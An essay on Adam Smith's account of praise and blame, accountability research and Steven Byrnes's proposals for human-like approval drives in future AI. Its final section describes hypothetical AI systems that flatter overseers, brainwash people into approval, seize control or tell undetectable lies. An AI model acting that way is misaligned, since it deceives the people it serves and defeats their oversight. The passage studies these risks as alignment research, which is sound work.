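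The figures also illustrate Smith's remark about uncertainty. A's approval raises the doctor's confidence that she acted rightly from 50% to 67% if she had no idea beforehand, but only from 95% to about 97% if she was already nearly sure. The flatterer applauds her equally often in both cases.

If she chooses Judge A, however, we learn less about her, because her motives may be mixed. Suppose she gives a weight of w to receiving applause and 1 − w to judging her own conduct correctly. If she believed A's verdicts, she would be correct about 70 decisions in 100: the 40 right ones he approves and the 30 wrong ones he does not. With the flatterer she could do no better than guess, and would be correct about 50. Consulting A is then worth 0.7(1 − w) + 0.6w to her, and consulting the flatterer is worth 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w. The two are equal when w is 0.4, so a doctor who gives applause a weight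 of 0.39 chooses A, as does one who gives it no weight.

If her colleagues admire people who submit to strict reviewers, she may also choose Judge A to win their praise. Letting her choose in secret would remove that motive, but she could still want the judge's own praise. Praise from a severe critic is a greater distinction than praise from a flatterer, so a vain person with some taste may prefer the critic's praise even if it comes less often.

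We also learn little from the doctor's choice of judge about how she will behave afterwards. Judge A approves 40% of wrong acts, and over a year of reviews she may learn which ones. Perhaps he likes to see many tests in a chart, including ones the patient did not need. She can then raise her approval rate by ordering more tests, without treating anybody better. If she does, she has become approval-seeking, even though she chose an honest judge for an honest reason.

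### Jean Calas and the force of blame

Blame is a harder case for Smith than praise. The case of Jean Calas, which he added in 1790, does not fit his rule that other people's opinions matter in proportion to our uncertainty. Calas knew he had not killed his son, so the verdict of the Toulouse court should hardly have mattered to him as a judgment on his conduct. He had every reason to fear the punishment, but Smith writes that Calas, with his last breath, seemed to protest less against its cruelty than against the disgrace it might bring upon his memory.

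Smith's remark that nobody knows perfectly what he is capable of explains part of this, because it means even an innocent man can doubt his own character. But that is very different from doubting what he did, and it seems too slight to account for the agony Smith describes. Most of the agony must come from the blame itself, so here the outer judge affects a person through something other than evidence.

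The same is true when loud and unanimous blame makes the inner judge hesitate. Smith attributes this effect to the "violence and loudness" of the blame, and neither is a reason to think it just. If Judge A disapproves of the doctor's decision, the probability that it was right falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If a second reviewer of equal quality reads the chart independently and also disapproves, it falls to 0.1. But if ten angry colleagues repeat what A said, it should stay at 0.25 because they add no information, even though they would shake her more than the two independent reviews.

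Smith adds that false blame affects people more deeply the greater their sensibility, delicacy and worth, while habitual offenders scarcely feel disgrace at all. This is a problem for any scheme of correction by public criticism, because people with the best consciences would suffer most from mistaken criticism and those who most needed correcting would notice criticism least.

Smith does set limits to the damage. The clamour unsettles the inner judge's verdict without quite reversing it, and Calas, though in anguish, did not confess. A wise man may often neglect praise, but Smith considers it prudent that in serious matters he carefully avoids even the probable imputation of blame. He will never do so, though, by doing something he judges blameworthy or by omitting any part of his duty.

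On this account even a wise man dreads blame for its own sake, and his inner judge decides how far he may act on that dread. The doctor stays within that limit if she writes fuller notes so that nobody can accuse her of haste. She goes beyond it if she orders a risky, unnecessary scan because a missed diagnosis would look worse. So the second premise is partly true, and truer of blame than of praise. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a person can be affected by a verdict and refuse to let it determine what she does.

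### A love redirected

How safe the love of praiseworthiness is when a person keeps meeting real judges depends partly on where that love comes from. In a book on Smith's account of virtue, Ryan Patrick Hanley held that it is "logically and temporally prior" to the love of praise. Sivertsen thinks this is almost certainly false. In his view, we first want other people's approval, which makes us look at ourselves from outside. We have to do that before we can see that people sometimes praise what does not deserve it, and we have to see that before we can want to deserve praise.

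He describes a gradual change in the spectator we imagine. At first we predict what other people will think of us. Then we consider what they would think if they were well informed, and finally what they should think if they were also impartial. We come to want the imagined spectator's approval instead of real people's, and because that spectator is an aspect of ourselves, we end up wanting to be able to sympathise with our own conduct. Sivertsen therefore calls the love of praiseworthiness "a love redirected". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has more recently drawn a similar connection between pride and imagined judges.

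*The Theory of Moral Sentiments* gives this reading some support. Smith calls the desire to please "original" but never calls the love of praiseworthiness that, and in the second edition he said that the inner tribunal got most of its authority from the outer one. The main evidence against the reading is his 1790 statement that the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness are in many respects distinct and independent. Sivertsen answers that Smith is describing the two after both have developed, when a person may follow the redirected love against the wishes of everybody around her. That answer is reasonable, since one desire can grow out of another and later conflict with it.

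Sivertsen also draws on research with children. In one experiment, infants of nine and fourteen months wanted others to help a puppet that shared their taste in snacks and to harm one that did not. In a study of older children, those aged five and six knew the norms of fair sharing but preferred to act selfishly, those aged seven and eight shared fairly without enjoying it, and those aged nine and ten shared fairly and enjoyed it. These results count against an inborn impartial conscience. They are weaker evidence for redirection, because children might come to care about fairness without turning a wish for approval inwards. As a further test, Sivertsen predicts that people who are better able to sympathise with themselves will show more moral autonomy.

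If Hanley is right that the love of praiseworthiness is an original desire, real applause might overpower it but could not turn it back into a love of praise. If Sivertsen is right, the two loves are the same desire directed at different spectators, and a desire that has changed its object once might change back. Each review would put the doctor in front of the kind of spectator whose approval she wanted as a child, when she did not yet have much of a conscience. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because, as Smith observes, very few people can be satisfied with knowing privately that they have acted well unless others acknowledge it too.

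She could protect herself by refusing all reviews, but then nothing would check her drift. Sivertsen warns against this extreme too, calling insensitivity to actual praise and blame "moral arrogance". He thinks it can mislead people as surely as vanity can, with potentially worse consequences, and cites Smith's discussions of false religion and fanaticism as examples.

Redirection, however, involves two changes. As a person matures, she changes whose opinion she consults about her conduct and whose approval she wants. Correction by real people has to undo only the first change. The doctor can consult her reviewers again to find out how an impartial and informed spectator would see her case. If they notice something she missed, she corrects her idea of what that spectator would say, but she still wants his approval. The redirection has reversed only when the reviewers' approval satisfies her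 by itself.

She might discover which has happened if the reviewers praised her by mistake. Suppose they commend her handling of a case, and she then finds that the chart they saw was missing the page recording that she gave a drug six hours late. Smith says that a wise man whose friends admire him for something he did not do would think it the greatest baseness not to "immediately undeceive them". If the doctor wants the approval of a spectator who has seen the whole chart, the reviewers' praise will mean nothing to her, and she will send them the page. If she wants the reviewers' approval, she has a reason to withhold the page.

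## What do people do when they know they will be judged?

A doctor who knows that someone will review her cases might treat her patients differently, think harder about them, or prepare excuses. Smith could judge which was likely only from his friends and his reading, but since the 1970s psychologists have tested the question in experiments. They tell some people, but not others, that they will have to justify their judgments. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability".

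### Conformity, self-criticism and defence

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 subjects about affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, tuition fees at the University of California and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some subjects learned that their answers would be anonymous and that researchers elsewhere would analyse them. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another subject in a recorded conversation. Some of these knew nothing about the other person's views, while others knew that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

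The experimenters also had some subjects write down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a scale, and had others write afterwards. Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, regardless of which side they favoured. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a writer had to connect such considerations, for instance by stating when one should outweigh the other.

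| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Liberalism of opinion, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Liberalism of opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 4.80 | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 4.68 | 1.39 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 | 1.32 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 4.37 | 1.47 | 4.67 |

Subjects who wrote down their thoughts before marking an opinion, and who knew their listener's politics, moved their opinions towards the listener's. Those who wrote first without knowing the listener's views hardly changed their opinions, but their thoughts were the most complex of any group. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, because the subjects seemed to be raising objections before a critic could. Subjects who had already marked an opinion did not adjust it to the audience, but if they expected to defend it, their thoughts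 were simpler than those of the anonymous subjects. Stating an opinion anonymously did not simplify people's thoughts, so they became defensive only when they had both committed to an opinion and expected an audience.

The timing of a review could therefore matter a good deal. If the doctor hears about it before she chooses a treatment and doesn't know what the reviewer prefers, she has a reason to consider what might be wrong with her first choice. If she knows that he likes to see many tests, she can order them. If she hears about it after writing her decision in the chart, she may think of reasons why it was right.

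Conformity took more thought than the experimenters had expected. Subjects shifted their opinions only when they had written down their thoughts first. If people adopted an acceptable opinion almost automatically to save effort, as the experimenters had supposed, the order of the tasks should have made no difference. The shift also shrank when the experimenters controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each subject had listed. They concluded that subjects had tried to imagine how their listener saw the issue and had partly adopted that view. The bankrupt in Smith's account does the same when he pictures his loss as his visitor sees it.

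Some of these subjects may therefore have sincerely changed their minds, but that doesn't mean the audience corrected them. The experimenters assigned listeners at random, so the listener a subject happened to get was no evidence about capital punishment. Yet subjects facing a liberal ended up more than a point away, on a seven-point scale, from subjects facing a conservative.

The results on personality are less clear. Socially anxious subjects did not shift noticeably more than anyone else, though we might expect them to if people conform because they want approval. Tetlock and colleagues warn that their design was weak for detecting such differences, and point out that most of their subjects were liberal, which probably made them less willing to move towards a conservative. The self-critical subjects' score of 2.05 is still low on a scale that runs to 7, so their thinking was not very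 balanced.

### When self-criticism improves judgment

People can think about nuclear weapons in complex ways and still be wrong, so we need experiments in which one answer is better than another. In a study of a murder trial, Tetlock tested whether people give too much weight to the evidence they see first. People who knew they would have to justify their verdict resisted this error, but according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his work, only if they knew before they saw the evidence and formed an impression.

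An audience reduces some of the errors that worried Smith. A chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists experiments in which accountability made people take contrary evidence more seriously and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. In another experiment, people who expected to explain and defend their ratings of themselves rated themselves less generously. That is the closest experimental counterpart to Smith's claim that we judge our own conduct too kindly until somebody else looks at it.

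The same chapter reports that accountability also made people more likely to be distracted by facts with little bearing on the question, and more likely to keep investing in a failing plan. Accountable people think harder, but that helps only if they know which facts matter. Suppose the doctor has a blood test that strongly suggests an infection, and she also knows that the patient is a keen gardener and recently changed jobs. If she expects to have to justify her diagnosis, she may try to take account of everything, and so give the blood test less weight than it deserves.

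Being judged affects people differently when their plan is already failing, because they have an earlier decision to defend. In a study by Fox and Staw that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision makers were most inclined to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Stopping the policy would have meant admitting a mistake to people who could dismiss them for it.

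Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when an audience makes people self-critical. They thought it most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be fairly well informed, want accuracy, care more about how people reached their judgment than about what they concluded, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Even then, accountability reduces only the errors that come from inattention or from ignoring relevant evidence. It can make judgment worse when the mistaken choice is the easiest to justify.

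These conditions partly support Smith's preference for strangers. A stranger's opinions are usually unknown, so we can't simply adopt them. But a stranger who reviews the doctor's work every month does not stay one, and may become as easy to please as a friend. Smith asked whether a judge was partial to the person judged, and the experiments suggest also asking how well that person can predict the judge's opinions.

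### Judging the method or the result

A reviewer can judge how a doctor reached her decision, which psychologists call process accountability, or what happened to the patient, which they call outcome accountability. The doctor who skipped the notes and prescribed a useless drug would have passed a review of outcomes, because her patient recovered. If she instead chose the best available drug, and it harmed one patient in twenty, a reviewer who looked only at outcomes would blame her for each harmed patient, although she decided correctly in every case.

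Experiments have mostly favoured process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that people put less additional money into a losing product when they expected others to evaluate how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. A person who can pass the review by showing that she weighed the options has less need to prove that her earlier choice was right.

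But *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter reviewing these experiments, notes blind spots in them, and longer studies in changing conditions have given a different result. The organisers of one ten-month forecasting tournament randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be judged on their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. Those judged on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on method, and the gap widened over time. Forecasting is well suited to judging people by accuracy because each person makes many forecasts and it becomes clear fairly soon who was right. A single patient's recovery is weak evidence of a doctor's skill, but the outcomes of a thousand patients may be better evidence than her carefully written notes, especially if she has learned what her reviewers like to read.

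Outside the laboratory, people usually know their audience. For *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Tetlock and colleagues cite similar evidence about negotiators, who find it harder to compromise when they must justify the deal to those they represent. Their constituents favour toughness, so the negotiators try to look tough. Smith's ambassador had the same kind of audience, since his countrymen admired him for duping a foreign minister.

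People who answer to several audiences cannot please all of them by conforming. Green and colleagues (2000) studied two responses to this problem in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*. People can avoid deciding, by passing the decision to somebody else, delaying it or leaving the situation, or they can work out a complex compromise. Smith once suggested that children imagine an impartial spectator because the real ones disagree, which is the more hopeful response. But a doctor whose two reviewers have opposite tastes might also start referring her difficult patients elsewhere.

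### Praise that informs and praise that controls

Accountability experiments mostly record what people think and say while they expect an audience. Other experiments test whether rewards change why people do something. In a typical one, people work on interesting puzzles, and some receive money or praise. The experimenter then leaves them alone with the puzzles and other things to do, and secretly records how long they keep working on the puzzles. Psychologists treat this free-choice time as a measure of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do an activity for its own sake.

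In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) restate the results of their 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments. Tangible rewards such as money and prizes reduced the time people chose to spend on an activity by 0.34 standard deviations, and praise increased it by 0.33. If the times follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people who were praised went on longer than the average person who was not. Praise had a larger effect on college students, at 0.43, than on children, for whom the effect was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

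They explain the difference by distinguishing two aspects of rewards. A reward is informational to the extent that a person learns from it that she is competent, and controlling to the extent that she feels pressured by it to behave in a certain way. Money offered in advance for doing a puzzle is mostly controlling. Praise is usually more informational, but it can also be controlling, for example if the experimenter adds that the person did as she should. In the few experiments that varied how the experimenter gave praise, informational praise raised intrinsic motivation by 0.66 and controlling praise lowered it by 0.44.

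A reviewer who tells the doctor that she was right to suspect an interaction between two drugs teaches her something about her treatment. If he instead tells her that she is doing just what the department expects and should keep it up, she learns mainly that he wants her to continue. This resembles the distinction between using a verdict as evidence and wanting it as a reward, but it concerns how the reviewer gives the verdict, not how the doctor uses it. She may still treasure an informative remark as a compliment, though the experiments suggest that the reviewer has some influence over how she uses his verdict.

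The meta-analysis was part of a long dispute. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, had combined about 100 studies and found that rewards harmed intrinsic motivation only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. Eisenberger and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation*, responded that the effect depends on what people must do to earn the reward. In their analysis, people rewarded for meeting vague standards were less likely to choose the task later, which they attributed to such rewards implying that the task was trivial.

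*The undermining effect is a reality after all*, a reply from Deci's side, rejects most of this but accepts one new finding from six studies. Among people told they will be evaluated by high standards, those who receive no reward are less intrinsically motivated than those who do. A doctor who gets severe reviews and no recognition might therefore lose some interest in her work.

The two camps disagree mainly about money and prizes. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* calls those effects a myth in its subtitle, but still reports them when people expect a tangible reward for an interesting task. Like Deci's side, it finds that praise for interesting tasks increases both free-choice activity and interest.

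Later experiments have supported parts of this picture. Murayama and colleagues (2010), in *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*, had people try to stop a watch at exactly five seconds. Those paid for success chose to play less afterwards, and activity in a brain region that responds to reward also fell. Albrecht and colleagues (2014), in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards on intrinsic motivation*, scanned 64 people and did not find that fall in activity once the money stopped. However, people who had received praise showed a stronger response to success after the praise stopped.

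These findings count against the fear that praise always replaces a person's own reasons with a wish for more praise. But the experiments measured enjoyment of puzzles, which is different from the love of praiseworthiness. A doctor has to read a patient's old notes, for example, even though it may never be enjoyable. The experimenters also didn't usually praise people for something popular but wrong, where the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness would favor different choices.

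### Elections that remove bad officials and bend good ones

Elections do produce such conflicts, because voters may favour the wrong decision and they control something that an official wants. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) presents a mathematical model of this, in which "politicians" are officials who must face re-election and "judges" are those who need not. An official in the model knows which action is best for the public, while the voters know only which one looks better to them. Whether or not the official shares the public's interests, she wants to take the action she prefers and to stay in office. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, calls the first of these wishes the desire to leave a legacy. He says that we often make officials run for office because this desire may not be enough.

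In a hypothetical example, 100 officials each make one decision per term for two terms. Eighty want what is best for the public, and 20 want the opposite. The popular action is the best one in 60% of cases. Without an election, the 80 good officials decide correctly in both terms and the 20 bad ones never do, so the public gets 160 correct decisions out of 200.

Now suppose there is an election between the terms, when voters know what each official did but not yet whether it was right. Suppose also that the officials care more about their legacy than their jobs, so each does what she prefers. Of the 80 good officials, 48 take the popular action, because it is best in 60% of cases. Of the 20 bad ones, 8 take it, because it is harmful in the other 40%. Voters re-elect these 56 officials, about 86% of whom are good, and replace the other 44 with newcomers, 80% of whom are good. The election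 removes 12 of the 20 bad officials, along with 32 good ones who had rightly taken the unpopular action. In the second term about 83 officials decide correctly, bringing the total for both terms to about 163.

If the officials care more about their jobs, all 100 take the popular action. The good ones are pandering whenever they believe that another action is right. The election disciplines the 20 bad officials, who now make 12 correct decisions in the first term instead of none, but the 80 good officials make only 48 instead of 80. Since everyone has acted alike, the voters learn nothing about who is good and have no reason to replace anybody. There are 60 correct decisions in the first term and 80 in the second, for a total of 140, which is fewer than there would have been without the election.

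Pandering can sometimes benefit the public. If only 50 of the officials had been good, the public would have got 100 correct decisions without an election and 110 with one, because following popular opinion would have been more reliable than trusting the officials. What the voters know matters even more. Suppose that, in the original example, they find out before the election whether each decision was right. Officials just as ambitious as before would then have to decide correctly to keep their jobs, so all 100 would do so in the first term and the total would rise to 180.

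Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials are most useful when the public knows little about which action is best, when finding out is difficult, and when it takes a long time to see whether a decision was good. They also warn that officials who follow majority opinion may neglect the welfare of minorities. Many medical decisions meet the first two conditions, so letting patients' families vote each year on which doctors to keep would be risky.

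### Sentencing before an election

Criminal courts allow a test of the model, because many American states elect the judges who pass sentence. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, expected these judges to become harsher as an election approached. They reasoned that voters know little about most sentences and are more likely to notice a sentence that is too light than one that is too heavy. A newspaper may report that a man whom a judge released early has committed another crime, but it can't report that a man still in prison would have committed none if released.

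Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that judges passed longer sentences the closer they were to standing for re-election. They attributed between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment in those cases to this effect.

Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State. Judges there gave sentences for serious crimes that were about 10% longer at the end of their electoral cycle than at the beginning, or about five and a half years instead of five. Washington's guidelines set a normal range for each sentence, but judges may depart from it. Departures above the range became 50% more common over the cycle and accounted for much of the increase in sentence length.

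Later research suggests that the pattern is not universal. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, added data from seven states to the earlier evidence, which came from only three. They found cycles in some states but not others, and linked the difference to how competitive judicial elections were. In Kansas, some districts hold contested elections for judges, while others only ask voters whether to keep the present judge. Gordon and Huber (2007), in *The Effect of Electoral Competitiveness on Incumbent Behavior*, found that judges in the contested districts passed harsher sentences, more because of the threat of a challenger than because voters chose harsher people. An audience apparently has little effect on a judge's sentences unless it can replace her.

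The pattern alone does not prove that judges pander. A defender of elections could say that judges are too lenient when voters are not paying attention, and that an approaching election makes them do their job. Either way, judges who treat similar cases differently at the two ends of the cycle must be wrong at one end or the other, because the punishment an offender deserves does not depend on the date of the next election. Pandering is the more plausible explanation, given why Huber and Gordon expected the pattern. Voters who cared about accuracy would object to sentences that were too long as well as too short. If they notice only the short ones, a judge who wants to be safe has a reason to lengthen sentences even if they were already long enough.

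### What people do when the audience leaves

An audience is most likely to correct people's judgment when they know about it before they commit to a position and don't know what it wants to hear. The audience also needs to be able to find out whether they were right, and to tell them without pressing them to comply. People are more likely to adjust their judgment to please the audience when they know which answer is popular, when the audience can't recognise a better one, and when it controls their jobs. If they have already taken a position in public, they may defend it instead. The same person may respond in all of these ways, depending on the audience and the timing.

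None of this shows why people behave as they do. In Tetlock's theory, self-critical people and conformists alike generally want the approval of whoever will judge them. Someone who does not know what a critic will say can protect herself by thinking of every objection in advance. A doctor who wanted only her reviewer's approval might therefore read every page of the old notes, if she knew he was competent but could not guess his preferences. An elected judge who lengthens sentences may care only about keeping his salary, not about praise.

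We can learn a little more by watching what people do after the audience leaves. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's opinion and snap back once the audience is gone. He also said that people sometimes move deliberately and sometimes without realizing it, so asking them would not always help. Someone who returns to their earlier view was probably responding to the audience more than to its reasons. The free-choice period in the puzzle experiments works in a similar way, since nobody is there to praise the person who carries on.

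Even what the doctor does after her reviews stop is only partial evidence of her motives. If she goes on reading old notes, she may have learned why they matter, she may have formed a habit, or she may expect the reviews to start again. If she gives it up, she may have wanted only the reviewer's approval, or she may have cared about her patients all along but begun to excuse herself again once nobody was checking, in which case she needs another review.

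## Would an artificial agent with a human-like approval drive face the same problem?

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has asked whether engineers could build something like a human conscience into "brain-like AGI". This artificial general intelligence would learn about the world much as a human brain does and could teach itself almost anything people can do. Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes doubts that today's language models will lead to one, though many researchers disagree. His proposals are hypotheses, and they rest on a theory of human motivation that neuroscientists have not yet confirmed.

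Asterisk explains that Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. One learns during a person's life. The other is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the rewards that shape this learning, for instance by making food pleasant to a hungry person. A brain-like AGI would have two similar systems, but programmers would write the second, which AI researchers call a reward function. Byrnes wants to know which human rewards they should imitate and which they should leave out, such as the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering.

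### Approval Reward

One reward Byrnes considers imitating is what he calls Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) says that it acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Suppose a man is talking to Zoe, whom he admires. If she seems pleased with him, his brain produces a reward, and if she seems annoyed, it produces a penalty. He comes to want her to like him and what he does. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including times when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes that this happens to most people thousands of times a day. For example, someone saving for a car may feel proud of the plan from the first week because she imagines telling her friends about it.

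This is close to Sivertsen's account of a love redirected, in which people first want real approval and later want the approval of an imagined spectator. But Byrnes's imagined judge need not be impartial or well informed. For example, a teenager may see himself through the eyes of older pupils he admires and take pride in whatever they value. Approval Reward would therefore give a machine an inner judge that might not be a good one.

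Byrnes contrasts a human-like approval drive with a simpler way of training a machine. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, Byrnes predicts that the robot will acquire only a "desire to be noticed following the rules", because it gets nothing for obeying them unnoticed. On his theory, a man's own reward function responds to what he is thinking, even though his friends can't read his mind. If he considers cheating Zoe and imagines her disgust, the penalty comes at once, even if she would never have found out.

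Byrnes grants that language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. He expects a brain-like AGI to lack it entirely unless programmers deliberately build it in, and he says nobody yet knows how.

### Approval now and approval later

A simpler approach would be to build a machine that just wants people to approve of its work. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, argues that this would fail whether the machine wanted approval soon or eventually. Suppose a company asks it for a plan to keep more powerful AI under control. If it only wants people to like the plan when they read it, it will be sycophantic and write the most convincing plan it can. That plan may not work, since specialists disagree so much that some must already be convinced by plans that would fail.

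If the machine instead wants people to be pleased in the long run, it has some reason to make the plan work, but also a reason to change the people. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently powerful machine would try to take control and brainwash them into approving.

In the earlier election example, ambitious officials decided correctly when voters could learn before the vote whether each decision had been right. The delay helped because the officials could not tamper with the voters' minds in the meantime. Byrnes's claim about eventual approval is therefore most plausible for a machine that is very powerful and wants little besides approval. For a weak machine that wanted lasting approval, good advice might be the easiest way to get it.

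One commenter on *Notes on technical alignment* proposes making the machine so risk-averse that it would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replies that the same preference would favour flattery, since advice that people are sure to like would guarantee the payment, while they might reject honest advice. The commenter answers that people could trust the machine to act without approving each plan. Byrnes objects that they would then have given up control over it, and it could take whatever it wanted without risk.

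An older proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano is meant to remove the motive for manipulation. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains it with a comparison from Abram Demski. One kind of agent picks the plan that its human supervisor will rate highest after it acts, so it has a reason to brainwash her into giving high ratings. An approval-directed agent instead judges a plan by how the supervisor, as she is now, would rate it. She would rate "brainwash the supervisor" very badly, so the agent rejects that plan.

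The supervisor can't realistically inspect every plan, since there might be billions, so the agent needs a learned model of her to serve as an inner judge. Demski points out that this model may differ from the real supervisor. It may also contain no more knowledge than she has, and so be unable to assess a plan based on scientific ideas she has never encountered.

Byrnes thinks that human pride works in a similar way. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, and he may be quite sure the trick would succeed. But when he considers it, he imagines how Hugh would react to the trick itself, and the plan repels him. Similarly, the doctor tells her reviewers about the page missing from the chart because she judges her silence as they would if they knew about it. Byrnes allows that Alex might have other motives strong enough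 to make him go ahead anyway.

### Whether pride needs real people

An imagined Hugh helps only if Alex keeps imagining him accurately. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether this kind of pride would last in a machine far more powerful than the people around it.

The pessimist thinks the desire for prestige is a strong motive in many people, but he argues that a vastly more powerful machine that wanted people to admire it would brainwash them into adoring fans. He makes a similar argument about Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, because that could happen. A machine much cleverer than people could invent lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so the fear of getting caught would not restrain it. The pessimist concludes that the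 wish for approval makes people cooperate only while they have comparable power and can shame one another.

The optimist replies that people also try to live up to judges who will never catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Someone who wants a real person's admiration may have a reason to manipulate them, but nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them. The optimist says this is very uncommon.

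The objection deserves more weight than that, because an imagined judge has only the opinions that somebody imagines for him. One reader of *6 reasons* reports replacing the abstract person whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional type of their own choosing. The reader had been "pathologically selfless" before, and afterwards felt proud of doing things for selfish benefit. This is one self-report, but it describes a way to corrupt an inner judge without deceiving him about any fact. Another reader observes that people find it hard to cheat their internal approver because they can't edit their own minds, and asks whether an AGI might do so.

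The pessimist's next argument is closer to Smith's. He says pride may work for a while on imagination alone, but in the long run it needs "real-world anchors", meaning actual experiences of winning approval and getting caught. People go wrong when they have no social contact, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". Lee's government detained opponents without trial, which may count against that description. Lee also had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments throughout, so his case can't show that a ruler does well without real judges. The optimist also suggests that the human need for anchors may depend on some adjustable setting, which engineers could change in a machine, but he can't say what it is.

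He then points out that Byrnes dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind it. Yet Byrnes is barely troubled by contradicting someone in public when he is confident that he is right, even though he knows they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears falling short of this standard even in private. A machine that feared only getting caught would be dangerous, because it would wait until it had a plan that could not fail.

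Byrnes concludes that pride of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only in an agent with the right kind of motivation. That concerns whether the agent would still want to be honest, not whether it would still know what honesty requires. A commenter on the post about approval-directed agents pressed Byrnes on the second question, saying that if imagined approval departs from what is actually good, no feedback exists to correct it. Byrnes answered that he is studying what brains can do, and that if a few people sometimes act from pride when they expect only scorn for it, then a brain can do that. This is a good reply about motive, but it doesn't show that those people's standards were sound, since a fanatic who acted proudly against everybody's advice would be just as good an example.

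### The updating dilemma

The pessimist thinks the need for anchors has a deep cause, which Byrnes calls "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose an agent receives labels, perhaps from people's approval, that mark things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. These labels train its immediate reactions, so that some ideas attract it and others repel it. Its designers must decide whether new labels should keep changing those reactions.

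If they should, the agent runs into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody aims at it. Suppose users label an agent's reports as honest or misleading. At first the reports are a page long and the users can check them. Later the agent designs machines that no user understands, and the users call a report honest if it is clear and reassuring. The agent then learns from each new label to reassure them. Even rare mistakes of this kind can do harm. If users wrongly approve of only two plans in every hundred, but those are the two they like best, an agent that always picks the best-liked plan will pick a bad one every time.

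If the labels stop, the agent's reactions stay the same while its understanding of the world changes. Suppose it learned an aversion to saying false things. Years later, it chooses which of ten million true facts each user will see, and it can predict what each user will conclude from them. Its aversion doesn't help it judge whether a selection is honest, because nobody labelled cases like that while it was learning.

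In the first case, real judges mislead the inner judge. The second case is drift, but Smith blamed drift on passion and self-interest, and this agent has neither distorted its standard nor made excuses. It judges exactly as it did before, but now goes wrong because it faces different questions.

Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, and says he has often rejected one only to run into the other. He tries to accept the dilemma as a fact of life, since humanity would face it even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he tentatively prefers continued updating, which he thinks is how humans already live. He would also have the first AGI think about the dangers of more powerful AI and discuss them with people, to delay some disruptive technologies. But he admits that hard philosophical thinking can change an agent's concepts without any new technology.

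He also trusts the agent to look ahead and protect the values it cares about. One commenter similarly suggests an AI that would predict where a change in its values might lead and refuse the change if it led to torture, for instance. This helps only if the agent's values are still good when it looks ahead. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants to follow social norms but also wants a certain future, and gradually and unintentionally shifts the norms towards that future. The optimist expects the AGI to notice the pattern and object. But if it is still learning from people's approval, its objection may weaken as people change their minds.

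### Two routes to pride

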